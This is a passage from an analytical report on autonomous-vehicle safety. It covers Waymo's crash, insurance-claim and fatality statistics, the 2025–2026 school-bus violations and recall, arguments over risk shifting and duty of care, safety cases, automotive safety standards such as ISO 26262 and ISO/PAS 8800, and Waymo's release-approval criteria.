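Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Researchers from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo counted third-party liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation for harm that the insured vehicle allegedly caused. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that the researchers found nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. These were 88% and 92% fewer, respectively, than for human-driven vehicles in the same areas.

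Compared with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. The injury result is imprecise because it is based on only two claims, and the true reduction could be as low as about 70%. Injured people may also file claims long after a crash, and Waymo took part in the study. Even so, claims are more closely tied to responsibility than crash counts are, and they point to a similar reduction.

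### Is the death rate settled?

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show parity with human drivers. Waymo has driven nearly that far, 271 million miles, but two people had died in crashes involving its driverless cars by the end of June 2026.

In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles stopped at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported that a passenger in another vehicle died, and that this was the first fatal US crash to involve a car with no one in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe rear-ended an empty Waymo that had stopped for a pedestrian, according to Waymo's account as reported by Boing Boing (2025). Another vehicle then struck and killed the motorcyclist, and its driver fled.

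A third death followed in August 2026, after the period covered by Waymo's figures. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Reyes Law, a law firm that reviewed the records, also counted three fatal crashes through August and found no proof that a Waymo had caused a death. The total may have risen since then. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) describes a crash in Phoenix on 16 November in which a speeding car hit a stopped Waymo, leaving one person with life-threatening injuries.

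With two deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to show that it matches the benchmark Kalra and Paddock used. At the benchmark rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths, which is too close to two for a meaningful comparison.

A better benchmark is the number of human-driven vehicles involved in fatal crashes, since a robotaxi operator also counts every fatal crash that involves one of its cars. Teoh and colleagues recorded 4,895 such vehicles in 222 billion miles, or about six per 271 million miles. Waymo had two over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, so the evidence leans in Waymo's favour but isn't conclusive. Waymo itself says it has too few miles to judge fatalities separately.

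The record is also too short to show whether Waymo's cars meet the European limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. If the cars averaged between 25 and 40 km/h, they drove for about 11 to 17 million hours. Two deaths in that time give a rate of 1.1 to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly above the limit, but a fleet exactly at the limit would have a 30% to 52% chance of at least two deaths over the same number of hours.

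### Other fleets

Calculating a crash rate requires data on both crashes and miles driven, and Waymo is the only large American operator that publishes enough of both. Understanding AI found that Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. But Tesla redacts most of the important details from its federal reports, including the description of each crash. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), published before the robotaxis launched, pointed out that researchers had no independent mileage data for Tesla's driver-assistance system and had to rely on averages that the company chose to publish.

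Over the same period, Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported five injury crashes, and the shuttle operator May Mobility reported two. Some of their vehicles had safety drivers. In one May Mobility crash, the safety driver had fallen asleep with a hand on the steering wheel, which prevented the car from steering. These reports identify particular failures but do not show whether either fleet is safer than human drivers.

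Baidu's Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government does not publish crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove people's posts about robotaxi crashes. In April 2026, Apollo Go cars stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes appear to have followed.

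Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless service in 2023, compared its first million driverless miles with the record of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) questioned research on ride-hail crash rates. The researchers had a high-confidence rate for a small part of the city but used a higher rate for the whole city, which makes any robotaxi look safer by comparison.

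### Before launch, and beyond the first cities

This evidence did not exist when Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars drove only 74,000 miles there without a driver that year. Human drivers would have had about 0.3 police-reported crashes over that distance, so even a record with no crashes would have shown almost nothing about safety. A company has to justify its first launch with track tests, simulation, supervised driving and its safety case, and its crash record can only show afterwards whether the decision was right. Waymo says it uses its safety case to judge whether its cars are "safe enough" before release, and then uses crash data to check that process.

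The record is more useful for detecting a bad update. From April through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes, but only one of their vehicles would have been in a fatal crash. A sharp rise in injuries would therefore show up within months, while a rise in deaths could go unnoticed for years.

The record is less useful for predicting how safe the cars will be in a new city. Jang's insurance paper used crashes from four cities to predict how often Waymo's cars would have reportable crashes elsewhere.

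| City | Median prediction (crashes per million miles) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20–3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14–8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05–11.3 |

The upper end of Miami's interval is about 250 times the lower end. The medians also look too low, since the lowest rate in the four original cities was 2.9. This is probably because the predictions leave out the effect of the software version in main use, which raises the rate about sixfold in the same model. Jang tried to improve the forecasts by learning which cities resemble each other, but calculated that it would take about twelve cities with driverless service to show whether this helps.

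Waymo's similar injury rates in five cities are more encouraging, but none of the five has much snow, and the figures exclude freeways. It also takes time to collect enough data from a new city. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

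The evidence applies even less well to other developers. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for companies with different sensors, software and safety procedures. Waymo's record shows that a fleet with learned perception and planning can have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers, but it is weak evidence about an end-to-end system that lacks Waymo's readable intermediate outputs and checking layer. Tesla is developing such a system but withholds the details outsiders would need to test it.

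## Why a low average crash rate may not settle the question

Some safety researchers think even a record as good as Waymo's isn't enough to call a fleet safe. A crash rate combines the harm to everyone on the road from every kind of mistake, so it doesn't show who gets hurt or whether a careful driver would have made the same mistakes.

### Who bears the risk

Suppose that automated cars replaced every human-driven car in a city, with these (invented) results:

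| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 70 | 25 | −45 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 30 | 45 | +15 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | −30 |

The change meets the criterion of positive risk balance because total deaths fall by 30%, but people who mostly walk are worse off. This could happen if the cars rarely hit each other but sometimes failed to recognise pedestrians. If all 15 extra deaths occurred in one district that used to have five a year, pedestrians there would face four times the risk, while the city's total would be the same.

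In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that developers should not shift risk onto children, pedestrians, road workers or other vulnerable groups, even if total harm falls. They cite a 2020 European expert report, which recommended that no category of road user face more risk than before.

People who defend relying on the average crash rate can answer that the 45 occupants who survive matter as much as the 15 pedestrians who die, and that a strict rule against shifting risk would result in 30 more deaths a year in this city. That is a strong argument if the city must either accept the cars as they are or reject them. But the city could usually also require lower speeds where people walk and keep most of the benefit.

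A rule against shifting risk is also hard to check. If researchers compare 20 groups of road users, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one group will appear worse off when none is. Small groups, meanwhile, have too few crashes to reveal a real increase. Raw counts by district can mislead too. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, also by Koopman and Widen, notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. But firefighters are called there unusually often, so the count alone doesn't show that robotaxis put its residents at greater risk.

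The evidence so far suggests that Waymo's cars are not shifting risk onto pedestrians. The company says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That is a reduction of about 92%, which is larger than the reduction in injury crashes overall. The figure doesn't separate children from adults.

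A low average crash rate can also be partly due to the car rather than the driving software, an effect Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. Suppose human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion km in average cars and 8 in new cars with automatic emergency braking, while the software causes 9 in the same new cars. The software appears 10% safer than average human driving, yet switching it on makes the new cars 12.5% more dangerous. Comparing the self-driving fleet with recent human-driven cars removes most of this problem, and Waymo still had a lower rate of insurance claims in that comparison.

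### Passing the school bus

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done this before.

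In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had features to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on.

Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later, NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask about 19 incidents that Austin's school district had documented (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The district wanted the cars off the road at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, saying its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 cars,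 all of which already had the new software. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were out, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The investigation is not a finding that the fix failed. A blog post, Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents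 It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

All of this would barely affect an average crash rate. Schools in Austin and Atlanta together documented 25 violations. Even if one in 100,000 such violations killed a child, these 25 would add only 0.00025 expected deaths to a record over which human drivers would have had about three deaths.

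Waymo's defenders can reply that the violations should carry so little weight in the average, because human drivers often pass stopped buses too. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services asks bus drivers to count violations on a single day, and its surveys suggest roughly 40 million a year nationwide, or about one for every 80,000 miles Americans drive. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week would illegally pass about 25 stopped buses in that time.

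Waymo may well do better than that, but the comparison is very rough. The 25 documented cases come from only two school systems, and Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA has kept confidential the number of incidents Waymo reported.

Average crash rates also support Waymo's refusal to suspend service in Austin. If human drivers replaced Waymo's cars for 100,000 miles a week during school-run hours (an invented figure), there would be about one more injury crash a month, based on Waymo's published crash rates for the city. But Waymo could also have kept its cars off streets with bus stops at those times, with a much smaller increase in injury crashes.

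Still, an error in a software update can recur in every car that has the update, whereas one human driver passing a bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do so. Once the company knows about the error, it can also choose whether to keep its cars on the road.

Numbers were still useful in this case. Waymo's engineers identified the cause while investigating a rise in the rate at which their cars passed school buses. That rate measured one behaviour instead of averaging all of them.

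### A duty of care

Koopman and Widen accept that an ADS should cause no more harm than human drivers, but they add other conditions. It must not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or drive negligently, meaning less carefully than an ordinarily prudent person would in the same circumstances. The developer must follow industry safety standards and fix known defects, judging each behaviour separately. In one of their hypothetical examples, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because a car rolled through a stop sign. They doubt that the public would accept this.

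The legal argument is that courts judge a person's conduct in the case before them. A driver who runs a red light while drunk is guilty even with a perfect 40-year record, and saving a thousand lives doesn't excuse a homicide. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for automated driving, with the manufacturer responsible.

They don't think avoiding legal blame is enough either. They describe a crash, modelled on one in California in 2022, in which a robotaxi turned left across the path of a speeding car. The robotaxi had predicted that the other car would obey a turn-only marking. When it didn't, the robotaxi stopped in its lane and the two collided. The speeding driver may have been more at fault, but a prudent driver in the robotaxi's place would have waited a few seconds for the car to pass.

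The same standard applies to a crash in Santa Monica in January 2026, in which a Waymo struck a child. NHTSA says the crash happened within two blocks of a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. If a prudent driver would have slowed down in those surroundings, Waymo's low crash rate elsewhere is no defence.

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats each condition as a threshold. A developer has to meet all of them, and an excellent result on one can't make up for failing another. He borrows this approach from the economist Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing.

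A system of thresholds has a drawback, because while a fleet stays off the road until it meets every condition, people who would fail several of them keep driving. Koopman and Widen also apply a strict rule to crashes that the car can no longer avoid. The car may try to reduce the harm, but not by endangering someone who was not already at risk. It would therefore hit a tree rather than swerve into one pedestrian, even if the swerve would save several passengers. They concede that the rule may not minimise total harm, but consider it defensible until people agree on something better, and expect such crashes to be rare.

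The conditions still require numerical limits. Koopman and Widen want negligent driving to be "vanishingly small", and Koopman rules out any "substantive" increase in risk for a group, but neither term specifies a limit. Someone has to decide, for example, how many stopped buses in a thousand a fleet may pass.

### What the public asks for

Surveys suggest that people want automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. In 2019 Liu, Yang and Xu published a survey of 499 people in the journal *Risk Analysis*. Each person judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable for one kind of vehicle, either self-driving or human-driven. The researchers fitted a curve for each kind and compared the risks that equal shares of people would accept. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk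 about a hundred times lower than today's.

In three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan examined why people demand such a high level of safety from self-driving cars. They attributed the demands largely to two biases: people distrust algorithms, and most people believe that they drive better than average. Someone who believes they drive more safely than three quarters of other drivers will see a car that matches the average driver as less safe than their own driving.

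If these demands became targets, it would be very hard to prove that a fleet met them. Under Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, a fleet would have to drive 1.1 to 1.4 billion miles without a death to show that it is four to five times as safe as human drivers, and 27.5 billion to show that it is a hundred times as safe.

It isn't obvious that regulators should adopt such targets. People find it hard to judge tiny probabilities in a questionnaire, and robotaxis already have plenty of paying passengers. If the demand for more than parity comes mainly from drivers who overrate themselves, meeting it could delay cars that would make those drivers safer. But a pedestrian who never agreed to share the street with a robotaxi has a better reason to make that demand, one that doesn't depend on bias.

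### The lives lost by waiting

The main argument for launching based on an average crash rate is that delay also kills people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled American road deaths under three policies, which allowed automated cars onto the market once they were 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They tested hundreds of combinations of assumptions, including how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. In the short term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly every case. In the long term, it did so in every case, by as many as half a million lives.

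A simplified example with invented figures shows where such a large difference can come from. Suppose human drivers would cause 400,000 deaths per decade.

| Policy | First decade | Second decade | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch early | 20% of driving, 30% safer | 60% of driving, 80% safer | 24,000 + 192,000 = 216,000 |
| Wait | No automated driving | 20% of driving, 90% safer | 72,000 |

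Launching early saves 144,000 more lives than waiting, but only 24,000 of them in the first decade. The other 120,000 depend on the cars being far more common in the second decade. If early crashes led to a ban after ten years, launching early would save only the first 24,000, and waiting would have been better.

By the same arithmetic, if the early cars were 30% more dangerous than human drivers, they would cause 24,000 extra deaths in the first decade, but launching early would still avoid 168,000 deaths over both decades. An argument based only on lifetime totals can therefore justify selling cars that are worse than human drivers. Koopman and Widen object that this transfers risk from future road users to present ones, for a benefit that may never arrive.

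Kalra and Groves's 10% threshold is also hard to use in a launch decision. By the method in Kalra's earlier report with Paddock, a fleet of 10,000 cars would have to drive about 51 billion miles, which would take more than 20 years, to have an 80% chance of confirming a 10% lower death rate. A regulator would have to rely on data about less severe crashes or on predictions.

Waymo has a stronger case for deployment than the barely better cars in the RAND model. Its 82% reduction in injury crashes would pass even the 75% threshold, if injuries are an acceptable substitute for deaths. The harm caused by delay is a serious argument for deploying a fleet with that record, but a company that has not yet launched can't use Waymo's record to make the same argument.

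### What numbers do that arguments can't

A crash rate can reveal danger that has no identifiable cause. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. More people would die, but investigators might find no particular defect to recall. They would need to compare death rates to see the problem, because they would miss it if they judged behaviours one at a time.

Setting a numerical target in advance also limits a developer's freedom to define success afterwards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that UL 4600, an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, calls a system safe when its risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The people who write the safety case therefore have considerable latitude to choose the criteria it must meet. Koopman, who co-wrote the paper, also helped to write UL 4600, so this description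 does not come from an opponent of the standard.

The written requirement for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, was a number, so outsiders can see that its developers applied a looser limit. They could not have seen this if the requirement had been worded as "misses are acceptably rare".

### Safety cases that confirm what their authors believe

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a British Nimrod patrol plane, which caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed key dangers. The people involved had assumed the plane was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.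 When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified.

Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 software experiment with John Knight, argued in a 2011 paper that the method itself encourages this. Engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and tend to interpret doubtful evidence favourably. She wanted them to try to show that it is unsafe instead. She also found little evidence that safety cases work better than other forms of regulation.

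Confirmation bias also affects statistics, since a company can choose a benchmark that makes it look good or decide which crashes count. A safety case at least puts the reasoning on paper, where critics can challenge it. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who know the system write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming from the start that the system is safe.

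One proposed remedy is to search for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false even though the evidence for it is correct. In eliminative argumentation, a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers gain confidence in a claim by ruling out specific doubts, and they record the doubts that remain.

A safety case might claim that a robotaxi stays still for a stopped school bus, and support the claim with track tests. A reviewer looking for defeaters, or reasons the claim might be false, would ask whether any other part of the software could tell the car to move, and might have noticed the features that keep it from blocking buses. Once engineers had dealt with those, the reviewer might next ask whether a remote assistant could give the car a wrong answer. Such doubts are easier to list in hindsight. The method can't rule out a doubt that no reviewer thinks of, so it helps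 to have reviewers who did not build the system and gain nothing from its launch.

The Nimrod also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ supported the sign-off of the safety case without having read BAE Systems' reports. Independence therefore helps little unless reviewers have the time and access to do the work, and the power to withhold approval.

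Developers can also set a numerical target for a claim before they have results. Suppose a company promises that its vehicles will pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. By the rule of three, it needs 3,000 consecutive encounters without a violation to show this with 95% confidence. A fleet that meets 100 stopped buses every school day would reach that number in six weeks. The company would have to repeat the test after any update that could affect this behaviour, but it could do so within one school term.

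## What the standards ask for and how companies decide to release

The five documents that shape most developers' safety work set out what kinds of evidence to gather, but leave the company to set almost every number about driving. For example, no industry standard specifies how many stopped school buses a self-driving vehicle may pass. ISO publishes four of the five documents and, as of December 2026, is revising all four.

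### Five documents

Developers usually start with ISO 26262 (*Road vehicles — Functional safety*), because carmakers already apply it to ordinary electronics. Under this standard, engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause, derive safety requirements from them, and record how they tested each requirement. The hardware failure-rate limits described earlier apply to the computer that runs a neural network, but the standard excludes "nominal performance", which includes how well the network recognises pedestrians.

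One rule in ISO 26262 sets a numerical limit on design faults. It lets an engineer reuse an existing component by arguing that it is "proven in use". At the strictest integrity level of the 2018 edition, the engineer must show with 70% confidence that the component causes fewer than one potentially dangerous incident per billion hours. That takes about 1.2 billion hours without an incident (ln(1 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 1.2), or 24 years for a fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each run for 5,000 hours a year. After retraining a network, the developer would have to start the count again unless they could show that the change was harmless.

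ISO is preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. On 14 October 2026 it began a 12-week ballot on a draft of the part that contains this rule. The draft still excludes nominal performance. The American safety company UL predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the new edition would include updates for artificial intelligence and appear in 2027.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, covers functional insufficiencies in both learned and hand-written software. It also covers foreseeable misuse and mistakes in remote assistance, such as the wrong answer that sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin. Developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the risk, and then test whether the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. They set both the criterion and the validation target themselves.

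The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely. *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), from Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, gives examples. Icy roads are known and unsafe, so Aurora keeps its trucks off them. Meeting a truck loaded with wind-turbine blades would be unknown and unsafe if no engineer had considered such a load. Aurora aims to find unknown, unsafe scenarios so that it can fix or avoid them. ISO began work on a draft of the standard's second edition in July 2026.

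UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case itself. It contains long lists of topics that a safety case must address, including machine learning, maintenance and the people who help the vehicle remotely. Developers can omit some topics if they justify doing so, and an independent assessor checks the safety case. The standard does not set a minimum level of driving performance. Its third edition, published in 2023, added material on heavy trucks.

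ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI elements in a vehicle. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), addresses the safety of an ADS as a whole. It applies to level 3 systems, which may ask a person in the vehicle to take over, and to level 4 systems, which do not rely on one. Its 158 pages cover design, testing and operation, as well as matters outside the vehicle, such as instructions for firefighters and the organisation of a robotaxi service. Its "example solutions" include numerical criteria and validation by calculating collision rates. An annex covers AI.

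The document, published in April 2025, exempts any ADS that was already in operation or under development, including Waymo's and Aurora's. ISO marked it for revision that December.

| Document | Covers | Main evidence | Numbers | Learned components | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions | Hazard analysis, requirements, tests, process records | Limits for hardware failures and for "proven in use" | Covers faults, not poor recognition | Third edition in draft |
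| ISO 21448 | Functional insufficiencies | Triggering conditions, scenario tests, validation | Set by the developer | Same approach as for other software | Second edition in early draft |
| UL 4600 | The safety case | Claims, arguments, independent assessment | Set by the developer | One of the topics to address | Third edition dates from 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI elements in the vehicle | Requirements, data, tests, assurance argument | Set by the developer | Main subject | To be replaced by a series |
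| ISO/TS 5083 | The whole ADS | Safety case, design, validation, monitoring | Examples only | Annex on AI | Marked for revision |

### Inside ISO/PAS 8800

In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (November 2024), Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues found that automotive standards paid less attention than general AI standards to data and to the whole life of a system. A month later, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which addressed both.

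ISO/PAS 8800 is used alongside the older standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) gives an example simpler than driving, software that estimates how much charge is left in a battery. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its trained models, while ISO 26262 still covers the conventional parts.

The work starts with safety requirements for the AI system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists six sources for these requirements: what the function has to do, the safety requirements the vehicle's designers assigned to it, the range of inputs it will receive, general safety properties of AI, a safety analysis, and weaknesses found in operation.

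For example, a truck must stop for a person lying in its lane. At 65 mph, with half a second to react and braking at 4 m/s² (assumed figures), it needs about 120 metres, so the network has to recognise the person at least that far away. The range of inputs includes people in different postures, clothes and light. Engineers might find through a safety analysis that a person lying down looks like a piece of burst tyre, and they might learn from fleet reports that the network does worse on wet roads.

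The developer still needs a limit on how often the network may fail to recognise such a person. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already broken the risk limit for the whole vehicle down into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that the older standards don't provide this breakdown for level 3 systems. Without it, a developer can follow every later step carefully and still work towards the wrong error rate.

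Data have their own life cycle, much like software. Engineers specify what the dataset must contain, plan how to get it, collect and label it, check it against the specification, and judge whether it suits the safety requirements. They then maintain it as roads and vehicles change. For the truck, the specification might require images of people lying at various angles to the lane, by day and by night. Aurora's trucks seldom encounter people crouching or lying on a highway, so the company stages and records such scenes on a test track. Engineers must keep the images for the final test separate from the training images. If the same few actors in the same jackets appear in both, the network may score well only because it has learned to recognise the jackets.

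The assurance argument then links the requirements, data and test results to a claim that the AI system's remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk. AMLAS offers templates for this argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that under ISO/PAS 8800, work on the argument spans the system's entire life. Developers who start writing it early can find out which data they lack while they still have time to collect them.

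After launch, the developer has to watch for inputs unlike the training data. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that checks a learned component against formally written rules while the vehicle is driving. A violation can trigger a move to a safe state, and engineers use the logged violations to improve the model or the rules. But if a network mistakes a person for a burst tyre and the vehicle breaks no rule until it hits them, the monitor logs no violation before the collision.

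ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidance on software tools that use AI, according to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body. Critic, the model that scores Waymo's planner, looks like such a tool. The document also focuses on machine learning in general and doesn't go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

A planned series of standards may fill some of these gaps. ISO registered the first part, on vocabulary, on 7 October 2026. The second will contain requirements that apply to any kind of AI, and later parts can add detail for particular methods. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project listed by the German standards institute DIN, began in June 2026, as did a companion project on measuring the safety of AI in vehicles.

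### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity that shows whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Under UL 4600, each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it casts doubt on the claim even if nobody has been hurt. The school-bus promise from the previous section can be written as an indicator for a fleet that encounters 500 stopped buses a week (invented figures).

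| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ADS passes fewer than one in 1,000 school buses that have their stop arm out. |
| Indicator | Number of buses passed illegally per week |
| Threshold | Three |
| Action | Halt the rollout of new software and keep the cars off streets with bus stops until engineers find the cause. |

The threshold of three violations in one week is a compromise. A fleet exactly at the limit would pass a bus every two weeks on average, and would reach three in one week only about once in 70 weeks. If an update made the fault ten times as common, the fleet would have an 88% chance of reaching the threshold within the first week. If the update only doubled the rate, the chance would be 8% a week, so the company would also have to count over longer periods. It would investigate every violation in any case.

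Violations and crashes are lagging indicators, which record harm or failure after the fact. Leading indicators, such as near misses, are meant to give earlier warning. Aurora gives the example of hard braking. Braking hard once may be good driving if it avoids a crash, but a rising rate suggests that something has changed, and Aurora then looks for the cause. Aurora does not publish the rate that prompts it to investigate.

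A leading indicator is useful only if it is related to harm. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of this to the UN working group on automated driving, according to the summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The test used recordings from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers in their own cars, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It compared how well different measures distinguished crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883. Time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, scored 0.832.

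Each score is an "area under the curve", the probability that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous on that measure than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. A measure no better than chance would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. Headway may have done better because a driver who tailgates at the same speed as the car ahead has a short gap but no closing speed, so the time to collision is infinite until the car ahead brakes.

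A score of 0.88 is good, but an individual warning still means little because crashes are so rare. Suppose the indicator's threshold is set so that it flags 80% of the stretches of driving that end in a crash and 20% of those that don't, which is consistent with that score. If one in 100,000 stretches ends in a crash, a million stretches include ten crashes. The indicator would flag eight of those ten, along with about 200,000 harmless stretches.

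The results also depend on how long before the crash researchers measure the gap, because the gap is bound to be short just before a rear-end collision. They also come from human drivers. An ADS that reacts faster might follow more closely at the same risk, while one that keeps long gaps might still fail to detect a person on the road. The Commission plans to extend the analysis to more datasets and to field data. For now, the results support using headway to notice changes in a fleet's driving, but not to calculate its crash rate.

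### How Waymo approves a release

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, describes how the company decides whether a new version is ready. It lists twelve acceptance criteria but avoids numerical targets.

| Criterion | What Waymo reviews | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, weak performance and misuse | Both |
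| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and what harm it could do | Judgement |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests | Both |
| Collision avoidance testing | Simulated emergencies, compared with a model of an attentive driver | Numbers |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Numbers |
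| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Numbers |
| Rules of the road | Test scores, violation rates and a sample of events | Both |
| Vulnerable road users | Combined results for pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Judgement |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Both |
| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by their worst plausible outcome | Judgement |
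| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", each with a deadline | Both |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet, with the option to suspend service | Judgement |

The last column is simplified, because people also have to judge how far to trust each number. The criteria cover the three layers of the safety case that *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) had described: the vehicle's hardware and software architecture, its behaviour on the road, and operations such as remote assistance.

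Three groups take part in the decision, all within Waymo. Each criterion has an owner, who proposes a target and reports on how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and makes a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before each review begins and, after the committee's recommendation, approves or rejects the release. A separate Waymo team writes the safety case, so that the people who run the tests are not the only ones to vouch for them, and another internal reviewer checks that team's work for bias.

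Waymo weighs the twelve results qualitatively because, Favarò and colleagues write, it is not currently possible to add up all the risks into one number. No criterion takes formal priority over the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides whether Waymo releases, although single events have blocked releases. Koopman's proposal, discussed in the previous section, is stricter because a developer would have to meet every threshold.

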